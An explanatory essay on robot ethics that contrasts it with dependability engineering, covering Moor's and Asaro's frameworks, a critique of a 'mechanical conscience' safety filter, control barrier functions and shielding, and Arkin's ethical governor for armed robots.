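# Robot ethics: what it asks about robot conduct that dependability engineering leaves open

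## What robot ethics and dependability engineering each study

Robot ethics is the study of moral questions about the design, use, conduct and treatment of robots. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers work on it, and the machines they discuss range from vacuum cleaners and driverless cars to armed drones and companions for people with dementia. Dependability engineering is a branch of computing that deals with whether a system delivers the service people rely on it for, without failing more often or more badly than they can accept. Both fields cover robots that could hurt someone if they broke. Robot ethics also covers robots that work exactly as their makers intended but still give people good reason to object.

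In most of this literature, a robot is a physical machine that takes in information through sensors and acts on its surroundings through wheels, motors or grippers. Driverless cars count as robots, as Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and very few robots look human. Some authors also use the word for software.

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), the philosopher Peter Asaro observed that people mean at least three things by "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems that engineers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. For a nursing robot, a software rule against restraining patients is an example of the first. Whether a hospital should buy the robot in order to employ fewer nurses is a question of the second kind, and whether it is wrong for visitors' children to kick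 the robot is a question of the third. Much of the technical work is in machine ethics, the attempt to build moral standards into machines' own choices.

Asaro wanted one framework for all of this because he thought every part of it was a matter of distributing responsibility among the people and machines in what he called a socio-technical system. His opening example is a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people. Should it obey its owner, the more powerful of the two, or whoever makes the more ethical request? A person can choose how to reason about such a conflict, but a robot's designers have made that choice in advance. Someone on the design team has therefore decided, possibly without noticing, whose ethics to build in, for what purpose and in whose interests.

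He also resisted a sharp line between machines that are moral agents and machines that are not. Children already fall in between, since they make choices but adults hold them only partly responsible. He thought robots would move along a similar continuum, from machines whose choices merely carry moral weight (as a roll of dice can), through machines that reason about values, to possibly something like full moral agency. He worried that people would attribute moral agency to robots too soon and use it to avoid responsibility for what they do through them, so he considered preventing harm far more important than the moral status of robots. He expected ordinary engineering to be enough for much of robotics. He considered an automated driver, for example, technically sophisticated but "morally simplistic", because if it is designed well for its environment and acts according to the design, nobody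 should get hurt.

### From Asimov's laws to machine ethics

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. The philosopher James Moor, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), found these laws reasonable at first sight but unworkable when followed literally. A household robot might have to leave home and travel the world preventing harm to strangers, or it might keep interfering with its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk. In both cases the robot would be following its rules without malfunction, and the fault would be in the rules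 themselves.

Research meetings came much later. Roboticists and philosophers held a first symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004, and in the autumn of 2005 the AAAI (2005), a society of artificial-intelligence researchers, hosted one on machine ethics, with papers on robotic utilitarians, on the legal status of machines and on ethical robots that use a formal logic of obligation. In 2006 Moor published a classification that people in the field still use. It has four kinds of ethical agent:

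- *Ethical-impact agents* have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey of Qatar.
- *Implicit ethical agents* carry ethical considerations in their design, usually about safety or security. A cash machine checks the account and pays out the right sum.
- *Explicit ethical agents* can pick out what matters ethically in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. For these Moor had to turn to fiction, and to Asimov's robots.
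- *Full ethical agents* can make such judgements and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the example.

The robot camel jockeys show that a machine can have an ethical effect even if none of its code concerns ethics. Camel owners in the Gulf states commonly used children as jockeys because a small, light rider lets the camel run faster, and press reports quoted by the University of Oxford (2017) credit the robots with freeing boys from slavery. The boundaries between the kinds of agent are loose, and Moor allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Czyszczoń (2025) has since asked whether the scheme is still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

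Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ethical agency was too much to hope for and implicit ethics was not enough. He didn't think a lack of consciousness ruled this out, since a chess program plays well without it. He considered the lack of common-sense knowledge the most serious obstacle. He also argued that showing a robot decides competently does not show that it ought to be the one deciding. Even if a robot could competently choose a woman's next meal, she would be justified in wanting to choose it herself. This point matters more here than his classification, and he repeated it in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a plainer 2009 version of the argument.

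In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach described three approaches to building an explicit ethical agent. Allen, a philosopher of mind and science, recalled in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he had begun by asking whether a computer could compute the ethical theories of Kant or Bentham. He and Wallach later called this the top-down approach, in which designers translate an existing theory or code into rules or calculations. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from many examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. Hybrid designs combine the two.

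Moral theories are rarely detailed enough for concrete cases, so a top-down designer has to interpret them and may lose or distort something in the process. A bottom-up machine may learn the wrong rule from its examples, or fail on a case unlike any of them. A later paper, *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics*, argues for top-down design where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve what to do in controversial settings.

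### Moral theories, and what researchers had built by 2020

Robot ethics mostly uses the standard moral theories. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and call it good if it maximises well-being. Deontologists judge it by whether it conforms to moral rules or duties. Virtue ethicists judge it by whether the person doing it shows good character, such as courage or kindness.

All three are hard to program. Duties conflict, and every exception makes the rule longer. A consequentialist machine needs a measure of well-being, and its answer can depend on which measure it uses. Character is the hardest, because nobody can tell from even several actions whether an agent is kind, and it isn't clear that a machine has a character at all.

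For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases, followed up related work and selected 49 papers that described 48 systems in enough detail to build them. The newest paper dated from 2018, so the survey covers the field before language models began to direct robots. Most of the designs were top-down, and logical reasoning was the most common technique. Only about a tenth relied purely on learning. Roughly a quarter used a real or simulated robot, and the rest were programs that took cases as input. Tolmeijer and colleagues classified fifteen of the systems as deontological, nine as consequentialist and none as based on virtue ethics alone.

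The lead for deontology is a little surprising. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, written by a robot builder, reports that building a robot with consequentialist ethics was practical, while it was much harder to see how to build one with either of the alternatives. Tolmeijer and colleagues grant that deontology looks easy to program at first glance because it is made of rules, but they go on to list the difficulties. They also suggest that this match between duties and programmable rules is perhaps why researchers mostly used classical AI techniques such as logic.

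Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each system by its moral theory, but after several rounds they still could not agree on four of the papers. The team sent its classifications to the systems' designers. Eighteen replied, and twelve of those suggested changes or further references, most of them minor.

Testing is the weakest part of this record. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, typically a few example scenarios with results that looked sensible. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks, and they explain that good ones are hard to develop because a test needs a right answer to compare the machine with. Public opinion can be wrong, as it once was about slavery, experts in ethics disagree with each other, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, including most lying. About half of the papers with a serious evaluation instead offered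 a formal proof that the system meets its specification, the statement of what it is meant to do. But such a proof assumes that a correct and widely accepted specification already exists.

### Correct service, and the ways it fails

Dependability engineers normally start with a specification and study what can go wrong from there. Their central vocabulary comes from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. A system's function is what its makers intend it to do, and its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a service failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service.

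A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error, and an error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never lead to one, because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it. One of Moor's examples is a program that stores years as two digits and so treats dates after 2000 as earlier than dates in the 1990s. The two-digit format is a fault, and it can lie dormant for decades. When the program processes a date in 2001, the fault becomes active and produces a wrong comparison in memory, which is an error. If the program then reports a customer's valid card as expired, the service has failed. That failure is in turn a fault for a larger system that depends on the program, and the sequence starts again there.

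Dependability has five attributes in this scheme. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to be repaired and modified. Security adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information.

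Engineers have four means of making a system dependable. Fault prevention keeps faults out, for instance through good design rules. Fault tolerance avoids failures despite faults, often by having several channels compute the same result. Fault removal finds and corrects faults, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and their likely consequences. People carry out all four imperfectly, and only the combination works well.

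Two parts of the paper by Avižienis and colleagues bear directly on ethics. The first is their account of failure, in which a service can fail either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". They thus distinguish the specification from what people actually need. A system may do what its specification requires and still be unacceptable to its users, and people may recognise this only afterwards, from the consequences. Failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". The second is their category for deliberate faults without malice, which covers decisions that somebody made on purpose, often to save money or preserve performance, and that turned out to be wrong.

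They lack a way to tell when a specification is wrong. The paper covers verification (checking a system against stated properties by proof, exhaustive analysis of a model or testing) at length, but gives validation (checking the specification itself) one paragraph. When harm raises the question of professional incompetence, the paper leaves that question to a board of inquiry or a court.

The other clause comes from the working definition of a dependable system as one that avoids service failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". (Later in the same paper the "and" becomes an "or", which must be the intended meaning, since otherwise a system that failed every hour in some trivial way would pass.) Real systems fail, so the definition needs a threshold, and someone has to set it. According to the paper, severity levels and acceptable probabilities depend on the application.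 Its example is the AAS, a planned replacement for American air traffic control systems. The original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundredfold increase. The paper cites this as a case of requirements set so high that they drive up cost. Perhaps five minutes was the better figure, but both numbers came from the parties to a contract rather than from the theory of dependability.

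### A robot that works as specified

Suppose a hospital buys a fleet of delivery robots that carry linen, meals and medicines between wards and fail once in 10,000 trips. The robots also film every patient they pass and store the footage, as their specification requires.

If one trip in 10,000 fails, a hospital whose robots make 200 trips a day will have a failure about every fifty days. A robot may arrive late, stop in a corridor or take its load to the wrong ward. An engineer can trace each failure back through an error to a fault, reduce the number next year and say what a further reduction would cost. But she can't determine from dependability theory whether one in 10,000 is good enough. Hardly anyone will mind that rate if the usual result is clean sheets arriving an hour late, but it may be intolerable if the result is a missing bag of blood in an operating theatre. Someone then has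 to weigh that risk to patients against the time the robots save for nurses.

The filming is a harder case, because the log has no entry for it. The robots are available and reliable, and making them more reliable would only lead them to film more patients. Nobody has been hurt, no one has tampered with the software, and repairs are easy. Confidentiality seems the most relevant attribute, but it covers only *unauthorised disclosure*. It would be a security failure if a hacker posted the footage online, but not if the hospital authorised the recording and kept the files locked.

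Dependability engineering also leaves open whose objection counts. The 2004 definitions describe a user as someone or something that receives service from the system, which here means the ward waiting for its delivery. A patient lying on a trolley in the corridor receives nothing from the robot. She is part of its environment, where the safety attribute covers catastrophic harm to her but little else. An engineer could redraw the boundaries to include the hospital and its patients in the system under study, and the definitions are meant to be broad enough for that, but somebody would have to make that choice, too, on other grounds.

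A defender of dependability engineering can reasonably argue that the hospital robot's function was always to move boxes in a way that patients can live with. The specification left that condition out, so the filming is a service failure caused by a specification fault. The 2004 paper allows this reading, but it works only for someone who has already concluded that the filming is wrong. Suppose the hospital disagrees, because the cameras keep the robots from running into people and staff have used the footage to work out how several patients fell. The two sides then accept all the same facts about the machines and still dispute whether a failure has occurred.

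Müller proposes that a problem belongs to the ethics of AI only if people do not readily know the right thing to do, and by that standard the filming qualifies. He notes that privacy has several aspects, including secrecy, control over information about oneself and the right to be let alone. Encryption keeps the footage secret but doesn't help a patient who wanted to be let alone. A consequentialist would weigh her discomfort against the injuries that the footage might help to prevent. A deontologist would ask whether filming sick people without their consent breaks a duty to them, whatever the benefits. A virtue ethicist would presumably ask how a considerate porter behaves, and a considerate porter would not film patients. Programming one of these theories into the robot would still require somebody to choose the theory.

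A norm is a standard that requires, permits or forbids something, and adding one to the specification changes what the engineer counts as a failure. If the specification forbids recording patients without their consent, every such recording becomes a failure that she can count, trace to its cause and remove. Robots that failed on one trip in 10,000 under the old specification now fail on every trip that takes them past a patient who has not agreed to the camera.

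## A formal model of dependability that takes norms as given

Once the hospital's specification contained a norm about filming, the engineer could count failures. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), information-security engineers in South Korea, try to do something similar for norms in general, using mathematics. Their preprint, *Mechanical Conscience*, describes a filter that corrects a robot's actions while it works, to keep it within norms of safety, privacy, fairness or law. They name two forerunners from machine ethics: the ethical governor, which checks a proposed action against norms, and the consequence engine, which simulates the results of each possible action. They also present their work as an extension of dependability theory, which they criticise for assessing systems in isolation against fixed specifications. Their main concern is groups of machines in which each machine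 follows its own rules but the group does something unacceptable.

The model is a standard type of penalty method from optimisation and contains no moral reasoning, despite its name. Most of it is simple enough to check by hand.

### How the filter works

For each norm, somebody first writes a *satisfaction function*, which takes the robot's state, its action and the context and returns a number φ. The robot satisfies the norm if φ is zero or more and violates it if φ is negative, and a more negative φ means a more severe violation. With a speed limit of 1 metre per second, for example, φ could be 1 minus the robot's speed, so a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second scores 0.4 and one moving at 1.5 scores −0.5.

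A penalty Ψ is then the sum of the violations, each weighted by the importance of its norm. Norms that the robot satisfies add nothing to the penalty.

The filter sits between the robot's ordinary controller and its motors. The controller proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the action *u* that minimises

(*u* − planned action)² + η × Ψ

The squared term keeps the robot close to its plan, and η sets how strongly the penalty shifts it away from that plan. The filter works without access to the controller's internals, so the controller can be a learned network or hand-written code.

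Batzorig and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the robot satisfies every norm, and that under mild conditions some action always minimises the sum. The first proof requires every weight to be positive, but their definition also allows a weight of zero, which would leave violations of that norm unpenalised. Under the conditions of the second proof, the filter always returns an action, but that action may still violate a norm.

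### Partial compliance

How far the filter corrects a robot depends on η. The following example checks the formulas and does not come from the preprint. Suppose the planned action is 2, the only norm requires *u* to be at most 1, its weight is 1, and η is 1. Keeping the action at 2 gives a penalty of 0 for changing the plan and 1 for violating the norm, and moving it to 1 swaps the two penalties. At 1.5 the penalties are 0.25 and 0.5, and their total of 0.75 is the lowest possible. The filter therefore returns 1.5, which leaves half of the violation. Full compliance here needs an η of at least 2.

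In this example, each unit of η moves the action by half a unit, however large the violation, until the robot complies. If the planned action is 5, an η of 1 reduces it to 4.5, and full compliance needs an η of at least 8. An engineer who tested the filter on a planned action of 2 and settled on an η of 2 would see full compliance, but if the controller later output 5, the filter would return 4. The filter therefore removes small violations entirely but lets most of a large one through, which is the opposite of what a safety device should do.

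Batzorig and colleagues write that the filter changes the plan "only as much as is necessary to restore normative acceptability". This is true only if η is large enough for the worst action the controller will ever propose. An engineer may be able to work out that worst case from the motors' limits, but the preprint gives no rule for doing so.

They also suggest raising each violation to a higher power when large violations matter more. With squared violations, each one shrinks to its original size divided by 1 + η, so an η of 1 halves every violation, large or small, and an η of 99 leaves one per cent. This version reduces large violations better, but no finite η removes a violation completely.

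### A score that hides violations and a total that never falls

The model includes two further quantities for people who monitor the robot. The first, the *conscience score*, is the weighted sum of all the φ values, positive and negative. Batzorig and colleagues treat a low score as an alarm.

Because the conscience score counts surpluses, a surplus on one norm can hide a breach of another. Suppose a hospital robot must stay 1 metre away from patients and actually stays 4 metres away, for a φ of 3. It also breaks a privacy norm by filming a patient, for a φ of −2. With equal weights, the conscience score is 1, which looks acceptable. If the robot backed off another metre and went on filming, the score would rise to 2. The filter uses the penalty Ψ, which ignores surpluses, so this flaw wouldn't change what the robot does. It would mislead the supervisor, though, who would do better to watch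 the penalty than the score.

The second quantity, *mechanical guilt*, is a running total of the penalties at each time step. Batzorig and colleagues use it to define their central goal, *resonant dependability*, a trust between people and machines that grows as both keep to norms they acknowledge. Formally, a system reaches this goal if its expected guilt tends to zero over time.

But every term in the total is zero or positive, so the total can never fall. It can tend to zero only if it is always zero, which means that violations must have probability zero. A robot that drives slightly too fast on its first morning and then behaves perfectly for ten years does not qualify. In one version of the model, the robot also incurs a penalty whenever it cannot tell with confidence whether an action is acceptable, so to qualify it must never be in doubt either.

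Perhaps they meant the average guilt per step, which a robot could lower by behaving well. That fix works only without the discount in their formula, which multiplies the penalty at step *t* by γ to the power *t*. If γ is 0.9, a robot that commits a violation of size 1 at every step never accumulates more than 10, so its average also tends to zero. Discounting is reasonable in planning, where the distant future matters less or is harder to predict, but it is poorly suited to a record of past conduct. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a violation after 100 seconds counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same violation at the start.

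### The simulation

Batzorig and colleagues tested the model on four simulated agents in a square workspace two units wide. Each agent had a randomly placed goal and a controller that drove it there directly, so their paths often crossed. A norm required every pair to stay at least 0.15 units apart, and a near-collision was any time step that violated it. They compared four set-ups over 200 episodes:

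| Set-up | Near-collisions (% of time steps) | Tasks completed (%) | Mechanical guilt (no filter = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 18.7 | 96.4 | 1.00 |
| Norms for each agent alone | 17.9 | 95.8 | 0.92 |
| Distance norm for pairs added | 3.1 | 92.2 | 0.18 |
| Norm against group deadlock added | 2.4 | 91.5 | 0.13 |

The full model cut near-collisions from 18.7% to 2.4% of time steps, while task completion fell by about five percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came with the distance norm. Batzorig and colleagues take this as evidence that regulating each agent separately cannot control risks that arise between agents. That is fair, but the result can also be read more simply as showing that the agents stopped crowding each other once they had a rule against it.

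Even so, the filter as printed could not have produced this result. The distance norm depends only on where the agents are, so at any given moment it penalizes every action equally and can't change which one is best. The simulation must have applied the norm to predicted positions, a step the formula leaves out. The norm also uses squared distance, so the filter pushes two agents apart less strongly the closer together they are. This may partly explain why some near-collisions remained.

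The other demonstration in the preprint kept a single simulated system within a fixed radius and a limit on its control input. All of these norms concern distances, control limits or deadlock. They do not include privacy or fairness, which appear throughout the argument for the model. Batzorig and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and say that it does not show how their filter compares with established methods.

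They also plot task reward against violations for different penalty strengths, calling strengths from about 0.8 to 2.0 "balanced" and anything higher "over-conservative". The curve can show how much reward is lost for each reduction in violations, but calling part of it balanced is a judgement about how much reward the reduction is worth. They prove that a stronger penalty never increases expected guilt, but the proof applies to a controller that plans optimally over a whole period. The filter corrects one step at a time, so a correction now could leave the robot in a worse position later.

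### Hard constraints

Engineers more often treat a safety limit as a hard constraint, a condition that every permitted action must meet. If the norm requires *u* to be at most 1, a hard filter returns 1 whether the planned action is 2 or 5, and engineers have no η to set.

An engineer can build such a filter with a *control barrier function*, which is positive while the machine is inside its safe region and zero at the edge. The engineer limits how fast the function's value can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero at the edge. A robot might be allowed to approach a wall at up to 4 metres per second from 4 metres away, up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, and not at all once it reaches the wall.

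Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied this to adaptive cruise control. The car should travel at 22 metres per second, a soft goal, but must always stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. In simulation, it reached the set speed when the road allowed and otherwise matched the speed of the car ahead. Their first version exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking, so they designed a barrier that allows for limited force. The 1.8 seconds comes from a rule of thumb for drivers, that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. The mathematical guarantee that the car keeps this gap doesn't establish that the gap is the right one.

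*Shielding* does a similar job for machines that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a simplified model of the machine's surroundings and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what happens over time. The shield blocks an action only if it could make a later violation unavoidable. In one example, a learning program controls the inflow to a 100-litre water tank. Water may enter at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could arrive before it may close again. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the method as ensuring provable safety. The proof depends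 on the simplified model, though, and if water came in at 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working correctly.

The water-tank rule about the valve applies to a period of several seconds. Mechanical guilt only adds up penalties from single steps, so a sequence of individually acceptable steps has no guilt unless someone adds the robot's history to the context that the norms can refer to. This is a problem for the model because its stated advantage is that it evaluates whole courses of behaviour.

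Hard constraints, however, can leave a machine with no permitted action. If one norm requires *u* to be at most 1 and another requires it to be at least 3, no action satisfies both, so a hard filter has nothing to return. The same happens if a car needs to brake harder than its brakes allow. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to work out in advance, for some simple classes of system, which states leave no permitted action. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how even a filter that always finds an action may leave a machine stuck short of its goal or going round in a loop.

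The mechanical conscience always returns an action. If the plan is 2 and the two conflicting norms have equal weight, it leaves the plan unchanged and breaks both norms by 1. If η is 2 and the second norm has twice the weight of the first, it returns 3. With the weights swapped, it returns 1. Always returning an action is an advantage for ethics, since duties often conflict and a robot still has to do something, even if that means standing still, but which duty it breaks then depends on the weights.

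Any of these filters can also fail. In *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022) repeat a point from Avižienis and colleagues that fault-handling mechanisms themselves need protection from faults. The mechanical conscience uses the same estimate of the robot's situation as the controller, so if the sensors miss a patient in the corridor, the controller plans a path through her and the filter approves it.

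### Norms specified in advance

Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes somebody can specify the satisfaction functions in advance, and that real norms may be "implicit, contested, or dynamically evolving". They suggest that a system could learn norms from human feedback, or that a language model could judge compliance while the robot works. Either would supply a value for φ, but somebody would still have to decide whose feedback to use or what instructions to give the language model.

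They argue that graduated penalties suit norms such as privacy and fairness, which are hard to state in logic. This seems doubtful, because a logical rule only has to settle whether the robot has broken a norm, while a satisfaction function also has to give the amount, in units that somebody can weigh against metres and seconds. For the hospital robot's camera, φ might count seconds of footage or the number of patients filmed. Counting seconds would let the robot reduce its penalty by hurrying past patients with the camera running, and counting patients would let it film the same woman all day with no extra penalty. The choice of unit also matters, because measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its penalty by a hundred.

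Even ordinary rules are hard to translate. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the British Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can but not to cut in. Drivers learn what this means from an instructor and from practice. The paper adds that definitions of fairness can conflict, so no system can satisfy all of them.

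Taking norms as given leaves open whose norms they are. The definition of resonant dependability compares the robot's behaviour with what "the human principal" accepts, as though there were only one. In the hospital, the ward manager may accept the filming while the patient on the trolley does not, but the formula allows only one answer.

The preprint also does not cover who sets the weights, or on what grounds. At any finite weight, the robot will film the patient whenever avoiding her would incur a larger penalty than filming her. A hospital might defend a particular weight, for example because a detour would delay urgent medicine, but the preprint has no method for choosing one.

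The model also leaves open who answers for a violation. Batzorig and colleagues recommend mechanical guilt as a signal that human overseers can audit, and a log of penalties could help an investigator. But their formula assigns the guilt to the machine, while Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that people expect responsibility from the team that designs and deploys a system and from the organisation behind it. If the robot films a patient because η was too low, the log will record the time and size of the violation, but that won't settle whether the engineer who chose η, the manager who approved the weights or the company that sold the filter owes the patient an explanation.

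## An ethical governor for armed robots

Between 2007 and 2012, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the original ethical governor for robots that carry weapons. He chose a field where many of the norms are already written down. The laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. Commanders add rules of engagement, which state when their forces may or must open fire.

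The ethical governor is named after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine's speed within bounds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on component" between the robot's ordinary control system and its actuators. When the control system proposes to use lethal force, the governor allows the action, replaces it with an acceptable one or blocks it. If it intervenes, it also notifies the operator. Its prohibitions are hard constraints rather than penalties, but the robot always has a permitted action because it can hold fire.

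### The checks on a proposed attack

Arkin and his group stored each rule as a record with its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a description in words and a logical formula. The formula for the rule against attacking cultural property, for example, is true if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Software turns the robot's sensor readings, its orders and outside intelligence into statements of the same kind, such as that a target is inside a designated kill zone or near a medical facility. A proposed attack then has to pass five checks:

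1. People must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack must serve a military need.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it can move to get a better view instead of firing.
3. No prohibition may apply. If a target the robot identified earlier has since surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take the person prisoner.
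4. At least one obligation must call for the attack.
5. A harm estimator searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm as possible to civilians and their property. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.

The governor is stricter than the law because it requires an obligation to attack, while the law generally permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants without requiring them to. How strict it is in practice depends on the commander, because a single order to engage every identified enemy in an area would meet this requirement for all of them.

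The search for the least harmful weapon follows the *principle of double intention*, which the philosopher Michael Walzer proposed in 1977. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided they are not out of proportion to the military gain. Walzer added that the attacker must try to reduce them. Arkin's design thus combines deontological prohibitions, which no military gain can override, with a consequentialist calculation that chooses the weapon within those limits. The calculation depends on how much military necessity someone has assigned to the target.

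### A funeral in the kill zone

Arkin's group tested a prototype in MissionLab, their simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside designated kill zones. Its control system proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, including a group of soldiers at a funeral in one of the kill zones. The governor blocks that attack because the soldiers are close to a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark, and reports the reason to the human commander.

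Arkin and colleagues based this loosely on a real event. According to press reports, the American military refrained from firing on a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan in 2006 because the rules of engagement prohibited attacks on cemeteries. The governor applied the same kind of rule and also withheld fire.

However, the rule protects only the cemetery. If the soldiers had held their funeral in an open field, the rule would not have applied and the proposal would have gone on to the remaining checks. The harm estimator might still have stopped the proposal, since the targets had little military value, but only if it predicted too much harm to civilians. An officer might object to bombing a funeral anywhere, but the robot would hold fire for that reason only if someone had anticipated the objection and written a rule for it.

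An engineer could run the prototype through thousands of such cases and count every attack that violated a prohibition as a service failure. But the simulator gave the governor correct information about who the soldiers were and where the cemetery was. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate target identification, with a measure of its uncertainty, and acknowledge that this was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. They did not test the governor on an armed robot in the field. Their results support the logic of the design, but don't show how often a real robot would have the correct facts to apply it to.

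Somebody also has to decide how certain the robot must be before it fires. If it fires whenever it is at least 95% certain of a target, and its estimates are accurate, up to one attack in twenty will hit the wrong person or thing. A threshold of 99% would reduce that limit to one in a hundred, but the robot would let more real enemies go. An engineer can measure both error rates, but those measurements don't determine which threshold is right.

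### Guilt and responsibility

A second component, the *ethical adaptor*, deals with attacks that go wrong. After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the estimate exceeds the governor's prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises a number called guilt. Operators can also raise it by criticising the robot. Arkin and colleagues say explicitly that guilt is only a variable and that they do not claim the robot feels anything.

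Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. Once the robot's guilt passes the threshold for a class, the robot can't use those weapons for the rest of the mission. If its guilt reaches the maximum, it can't use any weapons, although it can still do jobs such as reconnaissance.

In the simulated test, an unmanned helicopter carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun, and its maximum guilt was 100. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a nearby building, and the adaptor counted the harm like this:

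| What the adaptor counts | Weight | Amount | Guilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The total was 77, which the adaptor multiplied by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance. The result, 57.75, was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter then attacked a second target with its missiles and again caused more civilian casualties than it had predicted. This raised its guilt to the maximum and disabled all its weapons.

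Arkin and colleagues describe these figures as arbitrary placeholders, so it would be unfair to object that the damaged building counts for more than the two deaths in themselves. The multiplier is more open to objection because it is part of the design. The same attack would score 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance, so the robot may keep more of its weapons after the same deaths if the mission matters more. A commander might defend this, but it is a moral judgement. Oddly, the robot's own assessment also triggers no guilt when an attack kills exactly as many civilians as the robot predicted.

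The infinite weight could cause an ordinary software fault. Zero times infinity has no defined value, and in the standard arithmetic that computers use for decimals, the result is a special code meaning "not a number". A test of whether this code exceeds a threshold is always false. A careless programmer could therefore build an adaptor that left the robot fully armed however many civilians it had harmed, so long as no friendly soldier was hurt. The prototype must have handled this case separately, since it produced 57.75.

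The adaptor's guilt can only rise during a mission, like the mechanical guilt of Batzorig and colleagues. Arkin designed it this way so that a robot that has lost all its weapons stays unarmed until people have reviewed what happened. An operator can override the restriction, but only by explicitly taking responsibility and submitting to an external review.

Another component, the *responsibility advisor*, applies the same idea before the mission. It tells the operator what the rules will require and forbid the robot to do, and the operator must accept responsibility before the robot can use lethal force. This partly answers the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon did. Investigators can identify who accepted responsibility, but that doesn't establish that blaming this person would be fair if the robot made a mistake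 they couldn't have foreseen.

### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Arkin hypothesized that autonomous robots could eventually behave more humanely in war than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait to be sure of a target when a frightened soldier would shoot. It also has no anger or desire for revenge. It can carry more kinds of sensor than a person and combine more information in less time. It could also report violations by the soldiers around it.

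For evidence about soldiers, he used a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, conducted by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About a tenth said they had mistreated civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Many would not commit to reporting a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

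The survey makes it hard to defend human soldiers as a gold standard. But it measured soldiers' attitudes and what they admitted to doing, rather than how often they attack the wrong people, and there is no comparable figure for robots. A robot that never acts in anger could still kill more civilians than an angry soldier if it often mistakes them for combatants.

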